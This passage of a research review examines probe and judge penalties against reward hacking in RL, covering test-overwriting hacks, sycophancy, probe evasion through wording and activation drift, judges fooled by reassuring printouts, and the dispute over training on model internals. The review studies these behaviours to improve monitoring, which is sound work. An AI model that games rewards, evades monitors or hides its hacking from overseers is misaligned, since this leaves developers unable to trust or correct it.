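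On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of responses with high theater scores fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, judged 73% of responses free of theater, up from 49%. A new probe trained on the updated policy also showed a large drop. These checks make it unlikely that the policy had just learned to fool the original probe. But accuracy at the end of training was 18.3%, compared with 21.4% without the gate, and the paper's claim of an accuracy gain on this benchmark is based on the best checkpoint during training. Parekh and Goyal ran each condition only once.

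Yeung and Ramaswamy's second method used the probe to select training examples. The policy wrote eight responses to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores affected the update. The verifier still supplied the reward, so a wrong answer with a high probe score could be included in the update but was not rewarded. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain over 58.3%.

The average number of answers per response also fell, from 1.83 to 0.91, which the paper attributes to the policy learning to commit to an answer early. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer. If this run used the same sampling code as the others, every training response ended after its first answer, so selection could not have directly favoured writing fewer answers.

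They did not run the third method, which uses the probe as a baseline. The advantage of response $i$ among $G$ responses to a prompt becomes

$$A_i = v_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j.$$

The probe's scores for the other responses only estimate how well the policy usually does on the problem. They don't depend on response $i$, so their average effect on the gradient from that response is zero. However inaccurate the probe is, its errors only make the updates noisier, and the policy can't increase its expected reward by exploiting them.

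Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had already tested a similar design at a larger scale in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. A linear probe, updated throughout training, predicts the expected reward from the policy's activations. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and each response's activations set the baseline for the other. Average accuracy across 17 benchmarks was higher than with a strong variant of GRPO, by 1.35 points for one model and 1.96 points for another.

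Each response's baseline has to come from the other response's activations. When it came from the response's own activations, the score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7. Choi and colleagues explain that this biases the gradient. The advantage becomes $v_i-s_i$, which penalizes a high probe score, so training rewards the policy for writing responses that the probe rates as likely to fail.

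Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that, as a general rule, outcomes improve as less of the training signal comes from the probe. This fits Countdown, where the verifier is exact and training works without a probe. The rule doesn't carry over to a reward with a loophole that the probe is supposed to close. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, penalties that were too small or too rare failed to stop hacking. Dropping the responses the probe flagged prevented representation drift, but some policies still learned to hack through semantic evasion.

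## Probe penalties read from the model being trained

Yeung and Ramaswamy could not tell whether their policy had evaded the probe by changing its text or its activations. Wong and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two. Their probe reads the activations of the policy being trained, so the policy can be rewarded for changing them, which would be impossible if the probe read a frozen copy. The probe's output is used to lower the reward, but no gradient passes through the probe. Wong and colleagues consider this the most realistic way to use probes in large training runs.

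### Three tasks with loopholes

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. Each setup had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. The model answered without reasoning first.

| Task | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing all tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
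| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing instead with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggests | Sycophancy |
| Short biographies | Detail (with double weight), accuracy and writing quality | Inventing facts |

In the coding task, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. A response that defines its own run_tests() overwrites the real one, so wrong code can earn full reward. The researchers count a response as a hack if it overwrites run_tests() and would fail the real tests. They count a run as hacking if hacks come to outnumber correct answers, or if correct answers nearly disappear. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in hacking.

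The probe follows a design by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A small network first turns each token's activation into a vector $y_j$, and the probe then computes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{u\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{u\cdot y_j}},$$

where $v$ scores each token and $u$ decides how much the token counts. Wong and colleagues had first tried simpler probes that averaged the activations or read only the last token, but the policy easily evaded those as its responses grew longer.

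The main probe was trained on examples of lying, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance from other settings, since developers may not know in advance which hack a policy will find. It reads layer 22 of 36 and gives each response a score between 0 and 1. A response that scores above 0.48 loses 3 points, the same number that a correct solution earns. The probe's AUROC on coding hacks was 0.84.

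This penalty did not prevent hacking in most runs, and the trained models solved slightly fewer loophole-free problems than the original model.

### Evasion through text came first

To find out how the policy got past the probe, the researchers scored each response on activations from both the original and the trained model. The average difference, or representation drift, was −0.24 for this probe, enough to lower a hack's score from 0.70 to just below the cutoff.

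The policy began with semantic evasion, writing hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Its activations drifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. Someone who examined only the final model would find both semantic evasion and drift, and might wrongly conclude that the drift had let the hacking begin.

Wong and colleagues present the drift as a departure from earlier work because it occurred with an ordinary penalty added to a larger task reward. Gupta and Jenner had seen policies change their activations to evade a probe that supplied most of the reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues had seen the same evasion when gradients passed through the probe.

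The paper does not trace the mechanism. The weight changes that make low-scoring texts more likely may also lower the activations along the probe's direction for other texts.

Two results make it unlikely that the drift was just a side effect of learning to hack. Runs that dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them sometimes also ended in hacking but showed no drift. The drift was also concentrated around the layer with the penalty. Probes trained on the same data showed large drift at layer 22, some at layer 18, none at layer 9 and a slight upward drift at layers 27 and 35. A probe at a later layer might therefore still work as a held-out monitor, though the paper doesn't test this on a policy trained with penalties at several layers.

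### A probe trained on the hack itself

Developers who have already seen a policy hack its reward can train a probe on examples of the hacking. The researchers did this with responses from the first three unmonitored runs. They then repeated those three seeds, along with seven others, using the new probe as a penalty.

| Probe | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on deception in other settings | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
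| Trained on coding hacks, same seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Trained on coding hacks, new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The new probe suppressed hacking in both groups, but it avoided drift only on the seeds that had supplied its training data. This success is surprisingly narrow, since the seeds differ mainly in the order of the problems, and it rests on three runs. The probe had seen some of the training problems before, and the problems were easier than in the main experiments, so these runs may somewhat overstate how well it suppresses hacking. Most developers would also find it too expensive to complete a run, build a probe from it, and then repeat the run with the probe.

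False alarms may explain the drift on new seeds, where there was little hacking to hide. In one run with the deception probe, the researchers lowered the cutoff so far that the probe flagged about 60% of responses early in training, all of them wrongly. No hacking emerged, but the activations gradually drifted by about −0.2 until almost nothing triggered the probe.

A developer watching this run would have seen no hacks and fewer and fewer false alarms. But when the researchers tested the probe on a fixed set of known hacks, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. The drift had made the probe more accurate on the policy's current responses but much worse at catching hacks that might appear later. The researchers therefore recommend tracking drift even when the policy's responses look fine.

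### Random errors and systematic errors

A policy can exploit a monitor's errors only if those errors follow a pattern. To measure how much this matters, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time did as well as or better than real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving coding ability.

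They explain the results by comparing expected rewards. An undetected hack earns 3.5 points and a detected one 0.5. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor, a hack earns on average

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8.$$

When hacking typically breaks out, the policy solves about 35% of problems. An honest attempt therefore earns

$$0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25,$$

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. (The paper describes these as false alarms on correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires the monitor to flag a tenth of all honest attempts.) Trying to solve the problem pays better, and no style of hack can change that, because the errors are random.

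The same calculation can be done for the real monitors, using their measured detection rates:

| Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks caught | False alarms | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Deception probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Language-model judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

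Under the deception probe, hacking earned more reward from the start, without any evasion. The probe's accuracy didn't reflect this because its mistakes were mostly missed hacks. So part of the real monitors' disadvantage comes from catching too few hacks, not from the pattern in their errors. The fairest comparison is between the deception probe and the simulated 70% monitor, because for both, the rate of hacks caught exceeds the rate of false alarms by about 40 points. The simulated monitor still did at least as well, which is modest evidence that the pattern of errors matters too.

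More generally, let $P$ be the penalty, $t$ the share of hacks caught, $f$ the false positive rate and $c$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. Trying pays better than hacking when

$$P\,(t-f)>3\,(1-c).$$

On a problem that the policy can't yet solve, $c=0$, and even the 90% monitor needs a penalty of more than 3.75, but these experiments used 3. The averages of 0.8 and 1.25 don't show this shortfall. Because GRPO compares responses to the same problem, it would still reinforce hacking on the hardest problems.

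Easier problems were expected to reduce hacking for the same reason, and they did. Without a monitor, 60% of runs ended in hacking when the model could initially solve 49% of the problems, compared with all runs when it could solve 20%. When hacking did emerge on the easier problems, it started about 70 steps later. A correct answer receives the same reward as a hack, so a hack has little advantage in a group that already contains many correct answers. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems barely changed the results, so the lower hacking rate was not just due to the policies needing more time to find the loophole.

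### Stronger penalties and degenerate answers

The inequality suggests raising $P$ until hacking no longer increases the net reward. Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the cutoff, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the probe's score. They summarised each setup by the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps.

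Small or rare penalties lowered the policy's reward too little to push it toward evading the probe. Larger relative penalties went with less hacking (correlation −0.65). They also went with more negative drift, but that correlation was only −0.24, so penalty size poorly predicts drift in any one run.

The strongest setup used a proportional penalty of up to 6 points, twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the policy stopped solving problems. Across the project, only 12 of 670 runs degenerated like this, 10 of which involved a monitor.

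A probe penalty can give a useless program more reward than an honest but wrong solution or even a correct one. With invented probe scores, an honest but wrong solution that scores 0.3 receives $0.5-1.8=-1.3$, and a correct solution that scores 0.6 receives $3.5-3.6=-0.1$. A useless program that compiles and scores 0.03 receives $0.5-0.18=0.32$.

In one degenerate run, the policy answered a problem with a function that just returned its input. The probe scored this answer 0.03, with a drift of −0.65, which implies a score of about 0.68 on the original model's activations, well above the cutoff. Another answer printed "Hello, world!" and scored 0.14, with a drift of −0.70. A probe on a frozen copy of the original model would therefore have penalized both answers heavily and would not have rewarded this particular strategy. Average drift in the runs that collapsed under a probe was −0.62, the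 largest the researchers report.

A proportional penalty creates this pressure because, unlike an all-or-nothing one, it rewards a lower score even below the cutoff.

### Dropping flagged responses

Under screening, flagged responses don't affect the group's average reward or the policy gradient, though the KL penalty still applies to them.

An example shows why this prevented drift but not hacking. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a problem it can't solve: two honest failures, one hack that the probe catches and one that it misses. The table gives each response's reward minus the average reward of the responses that count.

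| Response | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure (each) | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| Caught hack | −0.75 | Left out |
| Missed hack | +2.25 | +2.0 |

The penalty and screening reinforce the missed hack almost equally, but only the penalty makes the caught hack less likely. This creates a direct contrast between two hacks with different probe scores, which probably drives the drift. Under screening, no response becomes less likely because of its score.

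Leaving hacks out also means that the policy never learns to avoid them. Even when the researchers screened with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in hacking. Their definition of a hack excludes failed attempts to overwrite the tests and responses that overwrite them but would have passed anyway. Both kinds stayed in the training data, and the correct responses earned full reward, so the policy learned to overwrite the tests and then did so with wrong answers too. Wong and colleagues recommend using a low cutoff for screening, which catches more of this related behaviour but also causes more false alarms.

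Unlike screening, Parekh and Goyal's gate leaves flagged responses in the group, so training pushes against them whenever other responses receive a reward.

### A task with an easy honest solution

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, the company behind the factuality experiment, found much milder effects on a probe. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles in which a file contained the answer and the prompt told the model not to open it. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a probe of the policy's own activations nearly eliminated file opening about as quickly, and honest solutions reached 96–98%.

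After training, the researchers tested the probe by running a fixed set of the original model's responses through the trained policy. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on permitted and prohibited actions, started at 0.98. After 150 updates, it was 0.57 if gradients had passed through the probe and 0.87–0.90 otherwise. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case.

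The runs in the 0.87–0.90 range apparently include those whose penalty came from a separate frozen model. Changing the policy's own activations could not reduce that penalty, so much of the remaining loss was probably a side effect of training.

Several differences could explain why Wong and colleagues saw more drift. The number puzzles were easy to solve honestly. The prompt gave a range for the target, which was always the lowest number in that range, so the policy could learn to do without the file. The penalty also shrank as the task rewards within a group became more alike, and disappeared when they were equal, so it put little pressure on the probe once nearly every attempt succeeded honestly. The tests differed too, and responses from the original model might not reveal a change that mainly affects the trained policy's own hacks.

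Removing the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs, which agrees with the failures of screening with perfect labels.

Fel and colleagues also used a harmfulness score computed from the policy's own activations as the entire reward, alongside a penalty that kept the policy close to a teacher model. The original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84 on one model and 0.85 on another. This evidence is weaker because each setting had only one seed, but it suggests that a probe can dominate the reward without losing much accuracy.

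### Language-model judges

Representation drift does not affect a judge that reads only the text. The main judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, was given a general description of the task and of reward hacking but was not told about the loophole. Most runs with judge penalties also ended in reward hacking, although the trained models solved slightly more problems than the original model.

The researchers used language models to list features of the hacks and checked which features correlated with the judge's mistakes. They conclude that the policy learned simple tricks, such as explaining the code or printing reassuring test results. The evidence for this is mixed. In the table below, a negative correlation means the judge was more often wrong about hacks with the feature.

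| Feature of the hack | Correlation with a correct verdict | Share without a monitor | Share with the judge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | −0.03 | 5% | 29% |
| Labelled test printouts | −0.03 | 5% | 21% |
| Starts directly with code | −0.13 | 90% | 64% |
| Prose before the code | +0.13 | 20% | 37% |
| Admits that the code is broken or inefficient | +0.17 | 42% | 6% |

If the policy had learned whatever fooled the judge, features with negative correlations should have become more common and those with positive correlations less common. The two features that the paper emphasises changed as predicted, but their correlations are tiny. The features in the third and fourth rows have larger correlations and changed in the opposite direction. The last row is the best evidence of evasion, because admissions of broken code revealed hacks to the judge and then nearly disappeared.

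The judges' accuracy before training did not predict which would do best. GLM 5.1 and Qwen were both about 85% accurate on the coding test set, but policies trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but the comparison covers only four judges. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen and hurt GLM.

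The policy's tricks also worked on judges it had never trained against. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43 points for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 points for three other judges. A second judge is therefore a weak held-out monitor for a policy trained against the first. Screening did not help with judges, as one would expect if it helps mainly by preventing drift.

### Why an earlier benchmark looked better

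The same researchers had reported a more encouraging result in *Steering RL Training* (2025), using an earlier version of the coding task. A probe penalty reduced hacking to 0% in all three runs, while one of three runs with a simulated 90%-accurate monitor ended in hacking. The probe did better even though it was only 80% accurate during training, and the researchers speculate that it may have detected precursors of hacking.

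A simpler explanation is that the probe may have missed hardly any hacks, while the simulated monitor missed a tenth of them by design. Each run produced about 51,000 responses, of which at most three were hacks, so nearly all of the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms. False alarms can slow learning, but unlike missed hacks, they don't make hacking more rewarding.

The two probes also had very different training data:

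| | 2025 benchmark | 2026 paper, main probe |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used to train the probe | Hacks on similar coding problems | Deception in other settings |
| AUROC on coding hacks | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Runs | 3 runs of 200 steps | 10 runs of 400 steps |

The 2026 probe trained on coding hacks also suppressed hacking, so the two sets of results largely agree. A probe trained on the hack can prevent it, but a general deception probe detects too little of it. The shorter runs probably matter less, because both kinds of evasion appeared within the first 200 steps in 2026. The 2025 benchmark did not measure drift, so its successful runs could have weakened the probe without anyone noticing.

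The problem also occurred in a 2025 run with a penalty of 3. Under the 90% accurate monitor, hacks received an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers about 0.5, so hacking spread. According to the post, a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for hacks to −0.10 but also made false alarms more harmful. In another run, the probe screened out more than half of the responses, and the few hacks it missed then dominated the updates.

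A user of the code wrote on the funding platform Manifund that the 2025 benchmark replicates. A later version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added the medical task and still said the best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole. The researchers have since become more cautious. An earlier abstract of the 2026 paper by Wong and colleagues said that better designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%, while the November version says that some of them reduced it to its level before training.

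### Medical questions and biographies

For the other two tasks, the researchers combined their improvements, using a lower cutoff, easier problems, and either screening (for probes) or a more capable judge. On the medical questions, the original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The improved version reduced it by 22.4 points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered medical accuracy by only 1.2 points. The improved judge did about as well, reducing sycophancy by 23.2 points.

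The medical probe recognised sycophancy poorly. Its AUROC was 0.65, and at the lower cutoff it caught 75% of hacks while flagging 48% of other responses. Such a probe is still usable for screening, where a false alarm only removes a training example. A penalty at the same cutoff would have lowered the reward for almost half of the acceptable answers.

The probe for biographies caught 68% of hallucinated examples in its training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged while the model was being trained. The improvements reduced hacking by just 9 points, compared with 86.2 points for the improved judge. Two of the changes, easier problems and screening, made the results slightly worse.

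The performance measure for biographies does not reflect this success. It adds up scores for detail, accuracy and quality, with a deduction for overly simple prose. The unmonitored model scored 1.46 and the model trained with the improved judge scored 1.25, even though the reference text supported only 11% of the unmonitored model's claims and 32% of the other model's. The unmonitored model scored higher because it made far more claims.

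These results may also overstate how well a developer could do against an unknown hack. The researchers chose the cutoffs for the medical and biography probes using labelled examples from those tasks, and they could measure all three loopholes.

These experiments also used a single small model. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised from one coding exploit to others much more readily. A model that generalises this way might find hacks unlike those a probe was trained on, and the probes here were weakest on such hacks.

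## The dispute over training on model internals

The probe that Wong and colleagues used to penalise hacks got worse at catching them as training went on. Some researchers would therefore rule out training on internals, which developers may need for checking whether a finished model is safe. Others think developers can avoid much of the damage, and want experiments to establish when it occurs.

### Internals as an independent test

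*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two statements of the objection to training on model internals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. Under his rule, a developer may train on a model's output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on the results of analyzing that process.

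The worry resembles the usual reason for keeping test data out of training. A developer who trains only on a model's behaviour can still look for cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers report that a monitor built on GPT-4o detected reward hacking in coding tasks much better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. If the developer trains on the reasoning too, the activations are still available as a check. But if the developer also trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, the developer may have no way left to tell whether the model has improved or only become harder to read.

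Auditors already use activations to detect what a model does not say. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, leaving the audited model unchanged. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 to show fewer signs of this belief in its activations, finding none would have been hard to interpret.

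Critics also disagree with supporters about the burden of proof. They predict that laboratories will adopt any useful technique unless someone shows that it hides bad behaviour, and they want evidence that a held-out monitor still works before anyone uses the technique on an important model.

### The case for studying it

Supporters of the research reply that every training signal is a proxy, including human ratings of behaviour, which models also exploit. They therefore see no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Internals might also help developers specify things that behaviour alone does not reveal, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

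Some point out that a reward model with a linear head is already a probe on the last layer, and that years of RLHF have not obviously ruined interpretability. But the reward model is a separate network from the policy, so RLHF never rewarded the policy for changing its own activations. This precedent therefore supports probes on frozen copies much more than probes on the policy.

A better argument is that whether the policy learns to fool the probe depends on what else it could learn. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward, so when an honest solution is available, fooling the probe only has to be harder than learning that solution. But if fooling the probe is the only route, the probe has to withstand everything the policy tries. The easy number puzzles of Fel and colleagues fit this account, as do the difficult programming problems on which Wong and colleagues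 saw hacking spread.

The purpose of the training also matters. A probe that discourages clumsy code, or helps a model adapt to a user's culture, probably has little to do with what a safety auditor needs. Reward hacking is a harder case because preventing it makes a model both safer and more useful. A developer may use a deception probe to prevent reward hacking and then want to use the same probe in an audit.

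Supporters also question how much there is to protect, since they do not yet trust any lie detector enough to rely on it. The Opus 4.6 audit weakens this point somewhat because it used activations as evidence, although the auditors also corroborated their findings with independent methods.

### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from early 2026, illustrates the idea with text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text teaches both habits. Goodfire breaks the update down using the features found by a sparse autoencoder. If $f_k$ is the vector for feature $k$, $a_{k,t}$ is how strongly the feature fires at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream there, the feature's share of the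 update over $T$ tokens is

$$c_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{k,t}\,(f_k\cdot g_t).$$

Each feature has a plain-language description, so a developer could see that an example would strengthen both arithmetic and pirate talk, and choose to keep only the arithmetic. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written constitution would make this choice for every example.

According to Goodfire, the obvious way to remove the pirate talk, deleting its direction from the gradient, fails because the training data still rewards pirate talk, so the model eventually learns another way to represent it. The company calls its alternative "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. It says some algorithms can select what a model learns without this problem, and cites related techniques such as gradient routing.

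The essay's main evidence is the factuality experiment, in which probes on a frozen copy still worked on the trained policy. That experiment supports using a frozen copy, but it provides little evidence about the method in the pirate example, because it used probe scores as rewards and did not select parts of the gradient.

Goodfire accepts that its approach conflicts with plans to keep interpretability as a test, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. A test happens only once before release, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The company admits that this separation has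 a limit, because many interpretability tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts. If training breaks a shared assumption, it could weaken both sets of tools.

### Checks that fail separately

Other researchers who have reviewed the experiments would accept training on model internals under certain conditions. The most important is that the developer keeps out of training some measure of alignment that is not closely correlated with the measures used in training.

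A held-out monitor can score well in testing and still fail this condition. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of hacks, and the policy learns to write only the hacks that the first one misses, producing each of them equally often.

| Errors of the two monitors | Hacks both miss before training | Second monitor catches before training | Second monitor catches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 90% | 90% |
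| Mostly shared | 8% | 90% | 20% |

The second monitor is equally accurate before training in both cases. To find out how useful it will be, a developer should test it on hacks that the first monitor misses.

Training may also change the policy's activations so that several probes get worse together, even if their original mistakes had little in common. Testing the probes on the original model would not reveal this. In the coding experiments, language-model judges shared too many blind spots to check one another well. Developers have more options with probes because they can fit them at other layers or on other data, and can fit new ones after training.

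### Retraining the probe

If a probe stops working during training, a developer could continue by fitting a new one to the policy's current activations every hundred steps or so. Some supporters of the research consider this more dangerous than keeping the probe's weights fixed.

They argue that training against one fixed probe may spoil only that probe, so a new probe fitted afterwards could still find the concept. Repeatedly refitting the probe during training puts pressure on every representation that such a probe can find. Suppose a model represents deception along ten separate directions. Training against a fixed probe might disrupt one of them and leave nine for an auditor to find, while ten rounds of refitting might disrupt all ten.

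One objection is that when a refitted linear probe finds a concept after the model has changed how it represents it, this is evidence that a linear probe may also find it after the next change. A different proposal is to refit the probe at every training step and let gradients pass through the fitting procedure. The model would then gain nothing by moving the concept to another direction, because the refitted probe would detect it there. The model could still avoid detection by encoding the concept in a way that no linear probe can read.

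The evidence is limited. When Wehner and Fritz passed gradients through fixed probes, new probes fitted after training recovered the lost accuracy, which supports the first half of the argument. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe only as a penalty in the reward, and found that refitting it periodically made no substantial difference to how honest the policies became. Their result doesn't show whether a probe fitted after many rounds would still work. The argument against refitting seems strongest when gradients pass through the probe, because each new probe then gives the optimiser an exact direction to suppress.

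### Whether policy gradients protect activations

Taufeeque and colleagues argued that policy gradients reward what a model writes, and put no direct pressure on the activations behind it. If $A_i$ is the advantage of response $y_i$, including any probe penalty, the update is proportional to

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

Now consider a small change $d$ to the weights that alters the activations but leaves the probability of every text the same. One example is to rotate the vectors in the residual stream slightly and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it so that the rotation has no effect on the output. A probe with fixed weights would then look in the wrong direction. Because $d$ does not change any text's probability, $d\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)=0$ for every response, and so

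$$d\cdot\Delta\theta=\sum_i A_i\,\big(d\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\big)=0.$$

This is true whatever the probe's scores are, so the update has no component along $d$. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which makes the cancellation inexact, but there is no obvious reason why the leftover movement would favour fooling the probe.)

Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning will still find whatever escapes detection. Most changes to the weights affect both the text and the activations. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input and so affects its later activations. If an undetected lie gets more reward than the truth, training will reinforce the lie and any internal changes that come with it.

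The lie can be rare at first. If one response in 10,000 contained a lie that the probe misses, a run with nearly 12 million rewards, as in Goodfire's factuality experiment, would produce about 1,200 such responses even if they never became more frequent. Sceptics add that reinforcement learning has taught models to solve problems they could hardly ever solve before, so a developer should not assume that a rare lie will go unreinforced. Blocking the gradient through the probe slows evasion, but sceptics object that it also slows the removal of the lies the probe does catch, which gives the policy more time to explore.

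Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that if breaking a safety rule earns more reward than obeying it, even after expected penalties from an imperfect monitor, training can teach an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle to get around. Further training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. The same incentive can favour motivated reasoning even when the reasoning itself is never scored. Baum thinks that better monitors help but lead to a contest in which even one loss for developers might be unacceptable. The argument does not depend on what the monitor reads, so switching from text to activations would not remove the incentive.

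Defenders of the original argument accept that a policy can find rare text that earns more reward, but they argue that evasion through text can be detected in more ways. The original model's activations may still be available as a reference, other probes may fail on different text, and a person may notice what is wrong with the text. A policy that could directly change the activations behind the same text might defeat probes without leaving any such sign.

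The evidence supports part of each side's case. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, policies first evaded the probe through their wording, as defenders would expect, but their activations drifted later. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw drift in ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward, and adding a probe penalty did not increase it. In their coding task, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe trained on the cheating still detected it perfectly. So a general deception probe can fail as a held-out monitor even if the developer never trains on it, and a developer who sees drift cannot assume that a penalty caused it.

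Studies have shown that models can defeat some activation monitors when deliberately rewarded for doing so. This does not establish that ordinary training would teach models to do the same, because evasion was the goal of these studies and models could not earn the reward by behaving honestly instead.

### Keeping the reward away from what the probe reads

Byrnes thinks that straightforward training of language models on interpretability readings is almost certainly a very bad idea. He defends a different design, based on a simplified picture of the brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, while desires assign a value to each thought or plan and change in response to reward. He argues that an interpretability tool can then read the beliefs and influence the reward without creating a gradient that pushes the beliefs toward a form the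 tool would misread.

Byrnes qualified this in February 2026. If the system already has a deceptive plan that does not trigger the tool and happens to try it, the reward will make it repeat that plan. The system might also reach such a plan in small steps, if each step earns slightly more reward. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than the usual one because the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs. Language models do not separate beliefs from what the reward trains in this way, and it is unclear whether anyone could train one that does without losing performance.

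A frozen copy achieves something similar more simply, because the reward never changes the network that the probe reads. But the probe then measures how the original model represents the policy's text, which may differ from what the policy represents while writing it. This difference matters little when the question is whether a factual claim is true, but much more for the uses that supporters find most attractive. If a trained policy behaves well only because it has learned to recognise tests, and its text does not show this, the frozen copy may have no representation of that motive for a probe to find. A probe on the policy itself could find it, but if training penalises what that probe finds, the reward again changes the network that the probe reads.

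### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Google has reported what happened when a penalty reached a different part of a model's thinking, the reasoning it writes down. The evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and concerns a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

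| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, since models often learn to hack during ordinary training.

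The number of hacks that the model mentioned probably fell by much less than 61%. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, of which about 89 were mentioned and 11 were not. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 not. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by about a tenth, while unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. The model apparently used fewer incriminating words even when it did mention a hack. A monitor that searched for such words would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

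The result carries over to activations only in part. Written reasoning consists of tokens that the policy samples, so a policy gradient can directly make an admission less likely. It cannot directly make an activation less likely while the text stays the same. The closest parallel in a probe experiment is therefore semantic evasion. If a probe reads the activations at reasoning tokens, a policy that leaves out an admission also changes those activations, and this can happen even when a frozen copy supplies them.

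The two signals also differ in what remains after training. If a policy stops writing about a hack but still carries it out, a monitor given only the reasoning cannot recover the missing words, although one given the solution may still detect the hack. With activations, a developer can try a new probe or another layer. But people can read reasoning without special tools, so they lose more when it becomes unreliable. Google's result is a good reason to check whether a penalty has merely hidden the behaviour, but it does not show how often a penalty on activations would do so.

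### What laboratories disclose

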